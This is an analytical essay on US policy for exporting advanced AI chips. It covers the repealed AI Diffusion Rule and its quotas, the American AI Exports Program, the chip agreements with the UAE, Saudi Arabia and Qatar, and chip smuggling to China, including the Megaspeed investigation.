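# Should the United States export its AI technology widely or restrict its spread?

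## The AI Diffusion Rule and why it was repealed

American companies design most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, and American cloud companies operate many of the largest data centres that house them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of those chips to China. A newer dispute is whether it should also limit sales to countries like Poland, India or Saudi Arabia. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes two competing pressures. Wide sales earn American firms a lot of money and draw wavering countries away from Chinese suppliers. But they also put powerful hardware in places where the US government has less control over who uses it and for what.

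In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of quotas and conditions on exports of AI technology. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and began to promote American AI abroad instead.

The AI stack is the set of layers that together deliver AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Customers can rent compute over a network from another country, so a rule about where chips go does not automatically determine who can use them.

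An export licence is government permission, often with conditions, to send a controlled item to a given country or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840.

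### What the rule required

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination, but loosened that requirement depending on the country, the size of the order and the buyer. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, preserves the text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The first tier was 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from those places could install any number of chips there. The third tier was Macau plus Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that applications for the third tier should be denied, which changed little from existing policy. Every other country was in the second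 tier.

BIS would normally approve licences for a second-tier country until the chips it had licensed there from 2025 through 2027 reached a total of 790,000,000 TPP. It would refuse licences beyond that cap.

Dividing that figure by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips allowed. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the TPP of Nvidia's H200 as 15,840. The older H100, the usual yardstick, has the same processor but different memory, according to the Institute for Progress. Its TPP is the same because TPP doesn't measure memory. The cap is therefore 790,000,000 ÷ 15,840, or about 49,900 H100-class chips, which the Biden White House (2025) rounded to 50,000 in its fact sheet. The rule's other allowances convert the same way.

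| Allowance | TPP in the rule | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, with no licence | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| One second-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 99,700 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,700 |

The country cap was a default, and it did not cover every chip a country could host. Orders under the 1,700-chip threshold did not count towards it, and a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American policy.

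The largest allowances went to data-centre operators that BIS had vetted. A company from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply to be a "national validated end user", with its own quota in each country where it won approval. That quota began at about 40,000 H100-class chips in early 2025 and grew each quarter until it reached the figure in the table. A company from the United States or another first-tier country could apply for "universal" status and build almost anywhere under a single authorisation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to either kind of operator would not count against the host country's cap.

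An operator with universal status could place no more than 25% of its total AI compute outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any single country there. An American operator also had to keep at least half its compute in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100-class chips would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 across the second tier, with at most 70,000 in a country such as India. Those 70,000 would have been in addition to India's default cap, which was itself lower than 70,000.

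To be approved, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and undergo an outside audit every year. The rule banned windows in server rooms and required either roving guards or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response. Operators had to count their chips for BIS twice a year and end any dependence on advanced chips and networking gear from Chinese makers. National operators also had to submit customer lists and show they could prove their chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

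The rule also covered model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets the initial threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers of closed models above that threshold needed a licence to send the weights abroad, though companies from first-tier countries had a broad exemption for their own secure facilities. BIS would by default deny licences for recipients from other countries. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. According to Carnegie Endowment, no model at the time exceeded the threshold.

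### Why the Biden administration wanted it

The most immediate worry was diversion, in which legally exported chips end up with a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. The Carnegie Endowment traces the rule to controls from 2023, when Washington began to require licences for chips going to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials suspected that Chinese institutions were renting American chips through foreign cloud providers or using shell companies to build data centres.

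They also wanted the most advanced AI training to stay in the United States and close allies, as Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said when the rule came out. They thought the American lead was small. In Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025), a senior official cites estimates that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. If compute determines who trains the best models, a large cluster in a non-allied country is a lasting transfer of capability, whatever its owner promises when buying it.

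The third reason was bargaining power, for which officials had a precedent. G42, an Emirati technology company, had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. The administration considered the deal a success but thought months of negotiation was far too long for one company. The Diffusion Rule published the terms for this kind of bargain, so any operator could read in advance what it had to give up and how many chips it would get in return.

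### The objections, and what the text supports

Cloud companies said they would lose customers. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) argued that buyers in second-tier countries could no longer be confident of getting the computing capacity they would need, and would turn to China. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards, which it credited with reducing diversion.

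Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal status, so chips in its Polish data centres would not have counted toward Poland's cap of 50,000. It already planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI budget in the United States, which is consistent with the requirement to keep half its compute there. The point about confidence is stronger. A customer choosing a cloud supplier for the next decade had reason to care that BIS had published country caps only to 2027, had declined to name later ones, and could revoke an operator's status.

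Oracle's attack was broader. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, written from a draft a week before the rule was published, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) called the rule an attempt to regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing for the first time. He argued that the government should watch the few enormous sites capable of training frontier models and leave ordinary data centres alone. He objected most to the security requirements. Few commercial data centres anywhere meet FedRAMP High, because few hold sensitive US government data, and refitting them would change the economics of the business. The final text supports this objection.

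Glueck's other objections are weaker. He dismissed the small-order exemption as "essentially a null set". That is nearly true for a cloud company, since the limit of 1,700 chips a year applied to the whole corporate group, but plainly false for a hospital or a university. He also wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that left the United States and 18 allies open and let approved operators put a quarter of their compute elsewhere.

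It is less clear whether Glueck was right that nobody had consulted the industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her agency had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers, according to Export Compliance Daily. Sullivan described eight months of meetings that included private-sector views. But the government opened formal public comment only after it had issued the rule. Companies then had 120 days to comply, twice as long as Glueck had expected, and a year to meet the strictest security conditions.

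The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar case about markets, warning of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" in a statement quoted by TecEx, a logistics firm. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, instead argued in a comment that the worldwide spread of American models is itself a resource, because only global use produces the data that developers need to improve them.

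That argument conflicts with the rule's text. The guidelines for approved operators let them sell access to models over the internet and rent out compute for running models, unless Washington restricted the same activities at home. An Indonesian bank could have gone on using an American chatbot and sending back usage data. The rule restricted who could hold the weights of the strongest closed models and who could train such models.

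Foreign governments objected to the ranking itself. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 EU members left out of the first tier, including Poland, Greece, Austria and Portugal. The European Commission responded in its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU is an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three ministers warned of artificial divisions in the single market.

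The first-tier exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips went. An Estonian firm building a data centre in Germany would have needed a licence that a German firm would not. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, said that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. The rule's list left 19 of NATO's 32 members outside the first tier.

The rule probably offended lower-ranked countries more than it harmed them in practice. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears for plans to train models on European supercomputers. But a machine with 20,000 H100-class chips would have used only two-fifths of a member state's cap, and the controls on training applied only to the most advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the rule would mainly affect the few countries with the ambition and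 means to build very large data centres. Still, a government that learns it ranks below its neighbour may start looking for other suppliers, even if it never reaches its quota.

Nearly all the critics relied on the prediction that countries would buy Chinese chips if they were refused American ones. Biden officials had debated this for a year and thought it was wrong for the time being. Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling in and stockpiling Western chips for its own use. A country that disliked the American terms had nowhere else to buy advanced AI chips. According to Carnegie's analysis, this leverage would erode as China learned to make them at scale.

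The rule had outside defenders too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it "national security 101", as Axios (2025) reported, and Anthropic's chief executive and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party backed it. In April, CNAS (2025), a security think tank, endorsed the rule's aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could set off a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. But it also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had alarmed partner countries, and urged the government to write only rules it had the staff to enforce.

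### The repeal

The new administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. A week before the compliance deadline, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that officials intended to replace the rule with something simpler. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS told enforcement staff to ignore it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation with new paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement, but its release did not address the argument that China had few chips to sell.

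The timing of the repeal suggests a further motive. On the same day, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Bloomberg reported that the administration was negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, while President Trump was visiting Riyadh. Those sales still needed licences under earlier Biden rules, which covered more than 40 countries. But the repeal removed the published terms for access to chips, and the administration went back to bargaining with one country at a time, which Biden's officials had found too slow.

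The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed on the books for another 18 months. Companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some provisions had written older BIS guidance into law, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. (The document says "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones said AI, because a presidential order now requires the term.) BIS removed the tiers, the caps and the control on model weights, but kept an exemption for chip-making supply chains and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

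Since the rule never operated, it provides no evidence about whether caps drive customers to China or whether vetted operators prevent diversion, and both sides' claims on these questions are still forecasts.

### The White House case for wide export

During Trump's visit to Riyadh, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for exporting American AI widely. He said that successful technology companies publish an interface, open an app store and let outsiders build on their platform, which becomes harder to displace as more people build on it. The United States should treat countries the same way, he said, and win the AI race by building "the biggest partner ecosystem", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US explore ways to build next generation of AI*. In his account, the Diffusion Rule had lost sight of its purpose, which was to keep chips from countries of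 concern. Economy Middle East reported him as saying that it was never meant to capture friends and allies. Two months later, at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania, he asked the question in the headline of Combs (2025), *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put more weight on what would happen if America held back. His office drafted the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's national AI strategy. A week after its release, he said at a Washington think tank that it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on an AI stack that was not American, and possibly an adversary's, Kharon reported. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), he told Asian and Pacific ministers in South Korea that the plan was meant to make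 the United States "the global partner of choice". *America's AI Export Strategy* (Botting, 2025) quotes his offer in that speech of a complete stack "packaged for each customer nation's convenience". An executive order the same summer set up a programme to sell such packages.

By early 2026 Kratsios was also answering the complaint that buying American technology makes a country dependent on the United States. At a summit in New Delhi he defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He advised countries to seek strategic autonomy and adopt AI quickly, and to give up on full self-sufficiency. They could keep sensitive data within their borders while building on American technology. This is a better offer than second-tier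 status, but a country that runs on American chips still needs an American licence for the next shipment.

The two administrations had closer aims than their language suggests. The Biden administration said in its fact sheet that it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which was also Kratsios's goal. They disagreed about what to ask of buyers in return. Biden's officials believed that buyers had no real alternative, so Washington could insist on audits, quotas and a break with Huawei and still make the sale. Sacks and Kratsios believed that an alternative was coming, and that customers won early would stay. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Sacks, the policy's chief advocate, claimed less than a year after the decision to sell to the UAE that it had been a turning point.

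Another weakness of the platform comparison is that a government cannot easily recall a warehouse of chips the way a software company can cut off a developer who breaks its terms. For this reason, the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, which was unsure whether Biden's or Trump's approach was right, called Trump's "almost impossible to reverse." Sacks had said in Riyadh that there was "not a risk" of the technology reaching the wrong hands through a friend like Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia was one customer among many, and the November 2026 rule that ended Biden's system also imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the danger of diversion.

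## The American AI Exports Program and the Gulf chip agreements

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the programme to sell American AI packages abroad. The Commerce Department approved the first packages only in November 2026. Meanwhile the administration negotiated directly with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar over hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The programme helps American companies find foreign customers. The Gulf agreements set how much compute particular customers may own, so most of the argument about security and bargaining power concerns the Gulf.

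### How the programme works

The program accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a full-stack package has to cover all five layers: hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies applied as "pre-set consortia", standing teams that can deliver every layer but don't need to have a buyer yet. The Commerce Department puts the successful teams on a "menu" that American officials offer to foreign governments and companies.

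An American company must lead each team, and the American subsidiary of a foreign parent doesn't qualify. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern". The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists these countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime.

The hardware is presumed to pass the American-content test if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. Commerce can still reject a package that meets this threshold or approve one that falls short, so it could allow chips from the Taiwanese factories that much of the industry relies on.

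For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. An open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it, even if someone else made it. A consortium could therefore offer a Canadian open-weight model, but not a Chinese one, because the call excludes open-weight models from countries of concern.

Commerce can make an exception for "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that supply the models or the largest share of the hardware for a package, but only in their own country. Mistral, the French AI developer, could in principle supply the models for a package in France but not for one in Morocco. The exception gives governments that want a domestic AI industry a reason to consider an American offer.

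Designation brings introductions to foreign officials, priority review of export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. One such lender, the Export-Import Bank, launched a financing scheme called ExportAI in May 2026. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. Commerce approves every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, without ranking them.

### What the first round produced

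Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, the assistant commerce secretary for global markets, told Congress that this was probably three times his department's estimate, as the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program by the time it designated the first 33 packages on 16 November.

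Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on its own cloud platform, and its AI agents use both Salesforce's models and other companies', according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Cloud services count towards the hardware layer, so a foreign ministry could buy a "full stack" like this one without importing any advanced chips.

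Salesforce also says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Before the first round closed, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce is a good example of this problem, because a company with an established foreign business will accept help from American diplomats, but its next sale may not be one that a Chinese rival would have won.

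In its call for proposals, Commerce required applicants to name their foreign competitors and said it would generally favour markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But it kept the right to designate a package for any market, so applicants did not have to show that government help would change the outcome.

Officials have mostly defended the programme by citing its purpose and popularity. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in an International Trade Administration release that it would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Fogel called it "a race America has to win" and pointed to the number of applications. The applications show that companies want government support, which costs them little, but they are not evidence that foreign buyers will change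 what they buy.

In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress recommended setting benchmarks for success, which would help settle the question. It also recommended setting minimum security standards for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of compute, and ending the requirement that American companies form consortia when they have no foreign partners.

The second round partly meets that last request. From 30 November companies could apply for help with a single deal, covering only the layers the customer wants. This "on-demand" track gives officials a named buyer, so they can check whether a Chinese company is also bidding. It will also attract companies that are about to sign a contract and want a government endorsement. Much depends on how carefully officials check the applications, but the Foreign Commercial Service, which runs the programme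 overseas, has only about 200 people and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts.

### What the Gulf states get

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE signed a partnership that reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42 would receive a fifth of them. The UAE promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

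The first permits excluded G42, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that only data centres run by approved American operators could use the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. But in November 2025 Commerce let G42 itself and Humain, its state-owned Saudi counterpart, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent.

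The buyers had wanted far more. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that Humain's figure included chips for data centres in the United States. Deliveries were also slow, with the first batch under the UAE partnership arriving in May 2026, a year after the signing.

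In July 2026 the administration made a much larger concession. A final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the UAE from two restrictive country lists, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons, and put it in Country Group A:5 with America's traditional allies. Just Security wrote that this gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology.

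Law firms read the rule more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access to licence exceptions but treats advanced computing separately. The Emirati government, approved companies, and American companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle can import AI chips without individual licences. The only approved Emirati businesses are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, and their approval is temporary. While it lasts, G42 no longer has to ask before each purchase, so the narrower reading makes little practical difference to the company.

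Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026. It allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 can go to American companies operating data centres in Qatar, and the other 100,000 are for QAI, a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

The Diffusion Rule would have capped a country like Qatar at the equivalent of about 49,900 H100 chips from 2025 through 2027. The table compares each agreement with that cap. The chips in the agreements are newer than the H100, and Blackwell chips have more than twice its total processing performance (TPP), so the last column is the better guide, though its figures are probably too low.

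| Agreement | Chips | Multiple of the old cap, if each equals one H100 | Multiple if each equals two H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| US operators in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| UAE partnership, each year (reported) | 500,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

QAI alone can therefore have at least four times the compute that the old cap allowed the whole country, and it has one more year to buy it. But that cap did not limit vetted companies. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved national operator could have installed the equivalent of 319,700 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. QAI's chips would exceed that total only if each had more than 3.2 times the computing power of an H100, as Nvidia's newest generation does.

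The American share would have been harder to fit within the old rule. An American operator could place at most 7% of its AI compute in any one country outside the first tier, so companies putting 200,000 chips in Qatar would have needed a combined total of about 2.9 million equally powerful chips worldwide.

The two approaches also differ in how much detail about security is public. The Diffusion Rule's published security standards were specific enough to cover guards and server-room windows. Qatar's agreement requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance, but the announcement gives no further detail.

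### Stargate UAE

The largest planned site in the region is a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of the UAE's reported quota. The first 250 megawatts, due in 2026, would hold nearly 90,000.

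Stargate UAE is OpenAI's project on this campus. OpenAI presented it in May 2025 as the first partnership of OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help governments build data centres and adapt its products to local needs. The company says the aim is to spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as AI that governments cannot use to amass control. That description fits this project oddly, because the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies and a state-owned company is building the site.

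The project is easier to defend as competition with China. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, according to Middle East AI News, and an American data centre there could serve those people quickly with American models. But serving them requires only enough chips to run finished models. A 5-gigawatt campus could also train new models, and most of the security concerns are about training.

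### Whether the Gulf is safe

Data centres in the Gulf faced more physical danger than most of the debate in 2025 assumed. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and had not returned by August. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video, although satellite images suggested that construction was continuing.

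The war also weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months on average in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's model found that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, given a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital invested. The Gulf still has cheap energy. Commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50% less than the global average, according to Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US Pax Silica*.

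Some members of Congress warned of security risks and growing Chinese influence when Commerce approved the first sales to the UAE, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. Just Security adds that lawmakers were echoing American intelligence agencies, and that G42 reportedly still had ties to Huawei even though it had removed its Huawei equipment under the Biden-era deal. Just Security expected scrutiny to grow if Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026.

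A Chinese company can use chips that stay in the UAE by renting them remotely. A legal note on Mondaq explains that Chinese-owned companies in the UAE already needed a licence to buy advanced chips themselves. But limits on renting to Chinese customers were among the conditions of the UAE's export licences. Just Security pointed out that when the July rule removed the need for those licences, it also removed the limits.

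Four months later, BIS closed much of this gap. Its November 2026 rule restricts chip exports to any foreign data centre that remotely supplies large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Because it restricts shipments, the rule is most effective against operators that still want more chips.

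Washington has much more control over chips run by an American company than over chips run by a foreign state-owned one. An American company that runs a data centre in Doha must obey American law, and courts can reach its staff and assets at home. Just Security also warns that the weights of American models may become harder to protect from theft in the UAE, because the American government now has less legal authority there and less knowledge of what happens. By these standards, Qatar's agreement, with two-thirds of the chips under American control and the rest under licence, is safer than the UAE's current terms.

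### The bargaining power that moves with the chips

Another objection comes from compute governance, the study of how governments can oversee AI through its hardware, and it would apply even if the data centres were perfectly secure. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that the sites are hard to hide. The host government can inspect them, set conditions on their use, cut off their power or, in an extreme case, seize them. The exporting country can do none of this directly, so if it later decides that the most powerful AI systems need new safety rules, it will have to negotiate with the host.

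Just Security applies this argument to the July rule. It says the administration gave away control over compute, possibly one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the years ahead, for very little. The UAE appeared to make no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more oversight if it happened.

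BIS explained the bargain differently, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect sensitive technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) reports that BIS also credited the country's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Rewarding a wartime partner is a reasonable use of export policy, but the United States gained little new from it because the UAE had already given much of that support.

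Before Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain, the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family started with relatives of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, according to Just Security. The timing doesn't prove that the payment led to the approval, but it makes it harder to trust that the national interest alone set the terms of the sales, especially when the government has not published them in full.

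The administration's main answer to its critics is that selling to the Gulf keeps China out. In November 2026 it was also drawing Israel, the UAE and Qatar into closer technological cooperation to reduce China's advantage, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). G42's earlier break with Huawei gives this answer some support, but it also supports the critics, because G42 agreed to it when American chips were scarce and it had to give something up to get them. The Gulf states are also still keeping other options open. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, recently put more money into a data centre near Paris built around Mistral.

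The UAE's terms give other countries a precedent to cite, and Just Security predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Gulf would ask for the same. Qatar instead got a large quota with conditions. A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

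The critics' case is weaker if they mean that Washington has no leverage left. Chips age quickly, and a customer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. BIS has also said it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. But this leverage shrinks as American companies come to depend on the same sites, since cutting off G42 would also disrupt the campus that OpenAI is counting on. BIS will soon have to decide whether to use that leverage, because G42's approval to import chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027 unless the agency extends it.

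## Diversion of chips to China through third countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can get them through a middleman, who buys them in a country where the sale is legal and smuggles them into China. It can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them remotely. Smuggling breaks American law, but renting was largely legal until November 2026. Both methods depend on chips that the United States has sold to somebody else, so the more countries it supplies, the more places BIS has to watch.

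### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate, made by the think tank CNAS in 2025, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. The range is wide enough to support very different policies. Ten thousand chips would make one medium-sized cluster, while 140,000 is nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary second-tier country over three years.

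Criminal cases help to set a lower limit on the number of chips smuggled. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, even $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips. The alleged shipments may span several years, and a charge is not a conviction. But if prosecutors are even roughly right, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low. The cases cannot set an upper limit, because they include only people who were caught.

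Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $40,000 each, that would be about 4,000 chips.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Under questioning in the Senate in December 2026, he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

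### Megaspeed

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) reports that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over roughly two years. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that is 120,000 to 160,000 chips, about as many as CNAS's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024. No authority has publicly shown that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

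The most detailed official account is *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Singaporean police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They established that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. They were still trying to find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations.

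Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the police were looking for false declarations under Singaporean law. They therefore depended on records held abroad. The ministry says that Supermicro, the American server supplier, gave them limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in late November that the inquiry would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating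 Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

The US Department of Commerce opened its inquiry earlier, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, when investigators also interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has told lawmakers that American authorities first asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. If so, Nvidia knew that authorities were interested in Megaspeed about half a year before it stopped selling to the company.

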